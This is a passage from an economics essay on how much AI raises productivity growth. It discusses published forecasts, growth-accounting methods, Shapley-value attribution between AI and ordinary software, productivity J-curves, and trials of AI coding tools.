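
Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points from their own inputs, so they don't rule out Acemoglu's result. They also estimate that AI will add about 0.8 points a year if it raises growth as much as digital technology did in the United States around 2000. This second estimate can't separate AI from other software, because it uses the record of computers and ordinary programs to predict what AI will do.

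### Estimates since 2024

Forecasters now have some data on how much people actually use AI. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) replaced the share of tasks worth automating with the share of work that people do with AI. They estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people used it about 10 percent of the time when doing those tasks, so AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of work.

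They assume that AI cuts the cost of that work by 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, or 26 to 36 percent, and that labour earns 60 percent of income. The TFP gain so far is then between 0.25 percent (0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30) and 0.38 percent (0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.45). This is close to the 0.3 percent productivity gain that executives in four countries reported for the past three years, although their figure measures sales per employee, not TFP.

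Acemoglu forecast a gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade, and on these figures AI had already produced roughly half of that by mid-2026. His forecast now looks too low, unless adoption is about to stall. We can't tell from these figures whether Aghion and Bunel's forecast is too high, because gains should start small and grow as more people use AI.

The 10 percent figure is a rough judgement. The researchers set it below the 18 percent of firms that used AI in late 2025, because those firms use AI for only a few tasks. The 14 percent comes from conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, and the paper comes from Anthropic's own research institute.

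Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for 2030 without assigning probabilities to them. The annual rates below are the MIT Stone Center's conversions.

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks affected | Share of that work done with AI | Fall in cost (logarithm) | Total TFP gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.7% | 0.12 |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 3.1% | 0.51 |
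| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 13.4% | 2.10 |

GDP rises by more than TFP in all three scenarios, because businesses also add capital. In the substantial scenario, GDP ends up 8.3 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Comparing one forecaster's GDP figure with another's TFP figure would therefore exaggerate their disagreement.

Some recent estimates are much higher because they measure time savings from usage data. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares Acemoglu's forecast with Anthropic's January 2026 estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year. Anthropic's figure falls to between 0.7 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks where Claude fails and for bottlenecks elsewhere in a job. In both forecasts, AI affects work that accounts for a little under a fifth of total wages. But the studies Acemoglu used found that people work 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while Anthropic's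 data imply 9 to 12 times as fast.

Adhikari offers three explanations. People choose to use Claude for tasks it does well, whereas in experiments, researchers choose the tasks. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without AI, so the estimates of Claude's usefulness came from Claude itself. The models of late 2025 were also much better than those in the early experiments.

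Usage data also make it harder to separate AI from ordinary software. In a trial, the control group has a known set of programs. When Claude estimates how long a report would take "without AI", the estimate depends on whether the imagined professional has a template, a good spreadsheet and a search engine. Assuming fewer tools increases the estimated gain from AI. Korinek and colleagues rely mainly on trials and evidence from leading firms, and their starting estimate of the gains is about a quarter as large, in logarithms, as an earlier one based on Claude conversations.

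Most economists don't expect the higher figures soon. In a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, they predicted that AI would improve significantly by 2030 but that US GDP and TFP would stay close to their historical trends (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, forecastingresearch newsletter).

### Software that someone still has to write

Acemoglu and the OECD economists base their exposure figures on work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated tasks from a US database of occupations. Bontadini and colleagues describe two exposure scores from this work. A task counts as exposed on the narrow score if a large language model (LLM) alone could at least halve the time it takes. On the wider score, it also counts if "additional software could be developed on top of the LLM" to achieve the same saving. Both forecasts put more emphasis on the wider score.

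The listed examples of additional software include a program that suggests live replies to customer service agents, the kind of program both customer-support studies tested. Others would summarise a company's latest internal data, search past legal cases or grade essays against a teacher's criteria. Such programs combine a model with ordinary code that finds the right documents and displays the results. A forecast based on the wider score therefore credits AI with gains that also depend on ordinary software, some of which did not exist when the researchers rated the tasks.

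Bontadini and colleagues point out that growth accounting would treat the additional software as capital deepening. The task formula counts the gain as TFP, so adding estimates from the two methods could count the same gain twice. The formula should also use the saving net of the software's cost. If an assistant saves $30 of an agent's time a day and costs $10 a day, the net saving is $20, but the customer-support studies measure only the time saved.

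Forecasters could use the narrow score alone. If a model without additional software could speed up only 10 percent of tasks instead of 30, the estimate in the simplified OECD calculation would fall from 0.18 to 0.06 points a year. The lower figure would roughly describe the gain from giving workers a general chatbot to use alongside their existing programs.

AI's full contribution would be more than 0.06 points, because the other 0.12 points also require a language model. Crediting those 0.12 points to ordinary software would be wrong, since the additional programs would be far less useful without the model. To find what AI adds to the tasks behind the 0.12 points, a forecaster would need to know how much time the best program without a model would save.

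The boundary between the scores also moves as AI improves. A model that can search a company's files and write its own code needs less additional software, so tasks move from the wider score to the narrow one. The narrow estimate would then rise even if the total gain from AI and software stayed the same.

Both scores are also based on larger time savings than the studies found. A task counts as exposed only if AI could halve the time it takes, but the customer-support assistant shortened chats by 9 percent. Forecasters multiply the share of exposed tasks by the smaller savings that researchers have measured on a few tasks. The result could be too low if AI does halve the time spent on exposed tasks, or too high if most of those tasks are harder than customer support or writing.

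### When task gains don't add up

At Alibaba, the assistant sped up one step of customer-support chats much more than the chats as a whole. It cut the time needed to identify a problem by 28 percent, but that step took only about 36 seconds of an eight-minute chat, so the whole chat became just 4 percent shorter. Customers were as likely as before to return with the same problem. If labour costs fall in proportion to chat length, a forecaster who applied the 28 percent to all customer-support work would overstate the saving almost sevenfold.

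Productivity gains can also stay within the firms that make them. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) argues that a firm's higher productivity raises TFP across the economy only if other firms catch up or if workers and capital move to the more efficient firms. In its breakdown of US data, the contribution of capital deepening rose from about 0.3 points a year in 2010–19 to 0.9 points since 2023, while TFP growth improved only modestly. The task formula predicts a rise in TFP, so the data so far offer little support for the larger forecasts.

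Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, but the error is minor for moderate ones. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the theorem's simple formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent from AI in production, while the exact solution is 2.9 percent.

For speedups as large as those in Anthropic's data, the estimated gain depends heavily on how the theorem is applied. If a task that costs 10 percent of GDP becomes ten times faster, it takes 90 percent less time. Multiplying the task's share of GDP by the time saved gives a gain of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent. Using the logarithm of the speedup gives 26 percent. The 9 percent figure is close to correct if the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, because the other 90 percent of costs don't change. The 26 percent figure is correct if people buy so much more of the cheaper task that its share of spending stays the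 same. According to Adhikari, Acemoglu used the first method and Anthropic the second, so some of the gap between their estimates comes from the choice of formula.

Like growth accounting, the theorem assumes competition, because it measures a task's worth by what businesses spend on it. Aghion and Bunel note that a few large companies dominate the supply of data and computing power for AI. They warn that growth could fall below their estimate if these companies keep out new competitors.

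Finally, the control group's software goes out of date. Alibaba compared its assistant with a searchable library of replies, then gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended. A ten-year forecast based on such a comparison assumes that the alternative to AI would never improve. If AI makes agents 15 percent more productive today, but better ordinary tools would have made agents without AI 1 percent more productive each year, the advantage shrinks to about 4 percent after ten years. It stays at 15 percent if agents with AI benefit equally from those tools. The advantage could also grow, since AI is improving too and the customer-support study behind the 2024 forecasts tested a model from 2020.

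## When AI and ordinary software depend on each other

A randomised trial measures what AI adds to the programs workers already use, but it can't determine how to divide the benefit of having both, because AI and ordinary software can make each other more useful. For example, a sales-forecasting model needs the records in a company's database, and the database becomes more valuable once the model can use it. When inputs depend on each other like this, even perfect data leaves more than one correct way to divide their contribution to growth.

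### One total, several contributions

In an invented economy, output depends on which of the two technologies businesses use:

| | Without ordinary software | With ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 100 | 104 |
| **With AI** | 101 | 110 |

Together, AI and ordinary software raise output from 100 to 110. If businesses already have the software, adding AI raises output from 104 to 110, so AI contributes 6. If AI comes first, it raises output from 100 to 101 and contributes only 1. Software likewise contributes 4 if it comes first and 9 if it comes second.

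Used separately, software adds 4 points and AI adds 1. The other 5 of the 10 points exist only when businesses use both technologies. Economists call this part the *interaction*. It doesn't belong to AI any more than to software, because removing either one eliminates all of it.

| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 110 − 104 | How much would output fall if AI disappeared and ordinary software stayed? |
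| 1 | 101 − 100 | How much would AI add to an economy with no ordinary software? |
| 3.5 | (6 + 1) ÷ 2 | How much credit does AI get if neither technology counts as the first? |
| 5 | 10 − 4 − 1 | How much of the gain requires both technologies? |

A company deciding whether to keep paying for AI needs to know how much growth would be lost without it. But economists can't add the losses from removing each technology to find what the two contributed together. Removing AI lowers growth by 6 points and removing ordinary software lowers it by 9, a total of 15, although the two technologies together added only 10.

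The 3.5 is AI's *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. To calculate it, an economist lists every order in which the inputs could arrive, works out what each input adds in each order, and takes each input's average. Software's Shapley value is (4 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6.5, so the two values add up to 10. With two inputs, this method splits the interaction equally.

Splitting the shared points equally is a convention, and the result depends on how the economist lists the inputs. Suppose the 5 shared points require AI, a database and cloud computing. If the economist counts the database and cloud computing as two inputs instead of one, each input gets a third of the 5 points instead of half. AI's Shapley value then falls from 3.5 to about 2.7, although nothing in the economy has changed.

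The contributions in growth accounting also add up to the total, but they depend on the order in which businesses adopt software and AI. Growth accounting values each year's increase in an input at what the input adds at that time. If businesses install all their software before they start using AI, software contributes 4 and AI contributes 6. If they install both gradually and at the same pace, and the interaction grows in proportion to each, software contributes 6.5 and AI contributes 3.5, the same as the Shapley values. Businesses had ordinary software for decades before generative AI, so accurate accounts would tend to credit AI with much of the interaction, even if AI could have done little alone.

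This result also depends on the assumption that each input is paid the value of what it adds. If a vendor raises the price of its database because AI has made the database more useful, some of the gain from using the two together counts as a contribution from ordinary software.

AI and software can also replace each other. Suppose software alone raises output from 100 to 104, AI alone raises it to 103, and both together raise it only to 105. AI then contributes 3 if it is counted first and 1 if it is counted last, and the interaction is −2.

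### Technologies that work in groups

As Bontadini and colleagues explain, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in 1990 that technology, organisation and incentives depend on each other, so firms have to choose them together. A factory that buys flexible machinery gains little unless it also changes people's jobs, its dealings with suppliers, the flow of information and how it rewards staff. The usual production function, which relates output to capital and labour, leaves out this coordination and assumes that the firm has already found a combination that fits together.

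One way to test whether AI and other software depend on each other is to check whether businesses adopt them together. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that 22.8 percent of US manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021. Plants used more AI if they also used cloud computing and predictive analytics (statistical forecasting). Having older computer equipment on the premises was not linked to greater AI use.

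Their longer study, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also found signs that ordinary software can replace AI. Plants that relied more on summary statistics and dashboards used less AI, other things equal. So whether AI and ordinary software help or replace each other seems to depend on the software.

Adoption patterns can't show how large the interaction between AI and other software is, because a manager who likes new technology may buy both even if neither helps the other. The European firm study by Aldasoro and colleagues came closer to a direct estimate. It found that AI had a larger effect at firms that invested more in software and data, but its software figures included AI.

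### Late returns on old investments

Complementary investments also take time to produce returns, so some of the growth that appears after AI arrives may come from older technology. In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson explains that companies have to train workers, restructure and design new processes before they benefit from a technology like AI. Accountants record the cost of this work but rarely count the results as an asset.

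Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $20 million of output a year. The company moves 10 of them to a year-long project to reorganise its work around a new customer database. Output falls to $18 million with the same hours, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If the reorganisation is worth $2 million, the company's true output hasn't fallen. The next year, everyone returns to normal work and output reaches $22 million. Measured productivity rises by 22 percent, and much of the gain appears as total factor productivity (TFP) because the accounts don't include the reorganisation among the company's assets.

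This pattern of a dip followed by a rise is the *productivity J-curve*. In growth accounting, the error is roughly:

**error in measured TFP growth ≈ (income share of unrecorded capital × its growth) − (unrecorded investment's share of output × its growth)**

Early in a technology's spread, unrecorded investment might equal 2 percent of output and grow by 30 percent in a year, while the capital built by that investment earns 1 percent of income and grows by 10 percent. Measured TFP growth is then 0.5 percentage points too low (0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5). If the investment later levels off while the capital earns 4 percent of income and still grows by 10 percent, measured TFP growth is 0.4 points too high.

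Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this idea to US data in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). After they adjusted for unrecorded investment connected with computer hardware and software, the level of TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in official figures, a gap that had built up over many years.

If the gap began to close after 2017, investments that businesses had made years earlier would have raised growth in official statistics. Closing a quarter of the gap over ten years would add nearly 0.4 percentage points a year to measured TFP growth, more than half of the 0.7-point pickup in labour productivity growth that Syverson reports. The estimate stops in 2017, so it can't show whether this happened. But the possibility weakens any argument that credits AI with the recent pickup just because AI is the newest technology.

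Comparisons between industries could also credit AI with gains from ordinary software because those gains can arrive late. Industries that relied heavily on software before 2022 probably made the largest unrecorded investments in training and reorganisation, and these investments may now be producing gains.

AI's own J-curve would cause the opposite error. Companies are now spending time on training and new processes for AI, which may lower measured productivity before the benefits appear. According to Syverson, the period of understatement for other technologies could last well over a decade, and it is too early to know where AI is on its curve. Without knowing this, economists can't easily test the J-curve with productivity figures alone, because slow growth fits the early part and fast growth fits the later part. They would need to measure the hidden investment itself.

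### Early losses in factories

McElheran and colleagues looked for a J-curve in data they collected with the US Census Bureau on individual manufacturers. Their 2021 survey asked plants separately about AI, predictive analytics, descriptive analytics, cloud computing and other computer equipment. The researchers could therefore compare plants with similar ordinary software, although some of what the survey called predictive analytics also learns from data.

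Plants with more AI at first appeared more productive, even after the researchers accounted for the plants' other digital tools. The advantage became statistically insignificant once they compared plants of similar size in the same industry. After they also controlled for management, organisation and capital, plants with an AI score one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity.

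The researchers then used plants' reports that a lack of AI expertise was holding them back as an instrument for AI use. This gave a TFP loss of about 44 percent for the same difference in AI use. The estimate describes only the plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample, not factories in general. These plants were less digital than average, so they may have had poor data for AI to learn from. A separate comparison of the same firms in 2012 and 2017 gave a loss of around 2 percent, much closer to the first estimate.

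These losses seem to come mainly from real disruption, rather than from missing entries in the accounts as in the J-curve model. In the estimates that used the instrument, plants with more AI held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants had the largest losses. Many dropped management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff, and this explains roughly half of their TFP loss. The losses fit Milgrom and Roberts's argument, since AI disrupted a set of practices that had worked together.

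Firms that used AI in 2017 later grew faster. Among younger plants, labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021 was about 2 percent higher for each standard deviation of AI use. But this estimate includes only businesses that survived, so it overstates the average gain if failed AI projects contributed to some of the closures. The study also covers factory AI from before ChatGPT, and generative AI may require less reorganisation.

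McElheran and colleagues warn that economists can easily credit AI with the gains from a wider move to digital tools. If a plant cleaned up its production records in 2015 for a forecasting program and used them in 2021 to train an AI model, the cleanup was a cost of the forecasting project, but part of the return came only when the plant used AI.

### Trials of coding tools

AI can also contribute to growth through the ordinary software that it helps people write.

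The first trials found large gains for programmers. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Developers with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished 55.8 percent faster than those without it. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The result is also weak evidence about a normal working week, because the trial tested only one well-defined task.

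*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports workplace trials in which Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers in 2022 and 2023. At the manufacturer, everyone got access within two months, but in random order. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are pieces of finished work that a developer submits for review.

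Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26 percent more pull requests a week, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 percent. The interval is wide partly because few developers took up the tool at first; at Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Less experienced developers gained more.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found the opposite effect in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from large open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points.

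METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before.

| Trial | Who took part | Effect of AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | 4,867 developers at three companies | 26% more tasks completed | 6% to 46% more |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | 19% more time per task | 2% to 39% more |
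| METR, from August 2025 | 10 developers from the first trial | 18% less time per task | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% less time per task | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers the later results unreliable and thinks the true time savings were probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, though lower pay may also have put them off. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task.

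The other differences between the trials have several plausible causes. The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects well and had less to gain from suggestions, while many in the company trials were junior. The tools also changed from programs that complete lines of code to agents that can carry out whole tasks.

METR's difficulties extend to other trials of AI, which also need people who will work with ordinary software alone. As developers come to rely on AI, fewer will agree to do so, and those who do are less typical. The comparison that best separates AI from other software is therefore becoming harder to make in software development, where AI use is most advanced.

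### From more code to more useful software

Estimates of how much code AI writes depend on what counts as AI-written. METR reported in February 2026 that one tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote about 4 percent of the changes developers saved on the code-sharing site GitHub. The estimate that AI assisted with nearly 30 percent of new US code at the end of 2024 is much higher because it covers every tool and includes code people wrote with AI's help. Neither figure measures how much of the code people would have written without AI.

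More code can also mean more work later. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) cites a study of open-source projects in which AI raised code contributions by 5.9 percent and coordination time by 8 percent. Another study found security weaknesses in roughly 30 percent of AI-generated pieces of code. The software analytics company GitClear reported a fourfold rise in duplicated code since AI assistants became common. Duplicated code makes a program larger without making it do more, and developers may have to fix the same fault in several places.

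These findings don't cancel the gains in the company trials, but counting finished tasks leaves out later repairs and gives minor and important features equal weight.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, estimated how AI had changed their work. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and METR suspects that many answers are too high.

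The gap can arise even when every answer is accurate, because people take on different work when AI makes it faster. Suppose a developer completes four important tasks in a 40-hour week, each taking 10 hours without AI. AI cuts each task to 8 hours, and she spends the 8 hours saved building eight data dashboards, which take an hour each with AI but would have taken 10 hours each without it. All this work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she works three times as fast. But if each dashboard is worth a tenth as much as an important task, the value of her work has risen by only 20 percent.

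Epoch AI makes a similar point about its estimates of how long AI-assisted programming would have taken without AI. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different, so the estimated time saved is an upper limit on the real gain.

### How AI-written software enters the accounts

When software companies use AI to write programs with fewer hours of work, the gains appear as higher total factor productivity in the software industries and, if software prices fall, as more software capital in other businesses. The figures don't show that AI caused either increase.

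The result is worse for programs that companies write for themselves. Statisticians value this "own-account" software at the cost of making it, because the company doesn't sell it. If AI cuts the cost of an inventory program from $1 million to $700,000, recorded investment falls by $300,000 even though the company has the same program. A deflator that measured the cost of a finished program would correct this, but one based on programmers' pay would not. With a pay-based deflator, AI would appear to reduce real investment in software, and any benefit from the extra programs that companies could now afford would appear elsewhere as TFP.

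A rough calculation shows how large AI's effect on software production might be. The software industries make up about 6.3 percent of value added in the US nonfarm business sector, according to Bontadini and colleagues. Completing 26 percent more tasks in the same time means spending about 21 percent less time on each. If every programmer saves that much time, and writing code accounts for a third of the industries' costs (an invented figure), the gain in TFP is 0.063 × 0.33 × 0.21, or about 0.4 percent. Spread over five years, this is 0.09 percentage points a year.

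That would be about a quarter of the production effect that Bontadini and colleagues found for all software in 2017–24, although businesses had coding assistants for only the last part of that period. Today's tools could have a larger effect than Copilot did in 2022–23, or a smaller one if much of the extra code has little value.

The gains can also build on themselves. Bontadini and colleagues describe a flywheel in which each improvement in AI makes the next one cheaper to develop. They expect other businesses to benefit more slowly, because those businesses have to reorganise before they can use the new software well. In the meantime, AI could raise productivity considerably in the software industries but little elsewhere.

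### Questions that have an answer

Many economists would reply that inputs depend on each other throughout the economy. A lorry delivers nothing without a driver, yet a haulage company can work out what it would gain from one more lorry without deciding how much of its existing business is due to lorries and how much to drivers. In the same way, economists can estimate what would happen if AI disappeared and today's other software stayed, even though the two depend on each other. In the invented economy, the answer is 6.

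This reply is correct, and the 6 is the easiest of the figures to estimate. Trials, and studies that compare firms while controlling for other digital tools, both aim to measure what AI adds to existing software. Estimating the other figures requires data from an economy that has AI but no ordinary software. Such an economy barely exists, since 91 percent of the plants in the 2021 manufacturing survey already stored some information digitally. Economists have almost no evidence on what AI would add alone, so they can't calculate the interaction or the Shapley values.

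How much output would fall without AI depends on how long companies have to adjust. If AI disappeared overnight, output would fall from 110 to 104. Given a few years, companies might write better ordinary programs to replace some of what AI did, and output might recover to 106, which would make AI's contribution 4 instead of 6.

AI-written programs would keep running without AI, so removing AI now would have a different effect from never having had it. Suppose 1 of the 4 points that ordinary software adds alone comes from programs that AI wrote and nobody would otherwise have written. Removing AI today would still lower output by 6 points at first. But if AI had never existed, output would be only 103, so AI's full contribution is 7 points. A company deciding whether to cancel its AI subscriptions needs the 6-point figure, while an economist estimating how much AI has added to growth so far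 needs the 7-point one.
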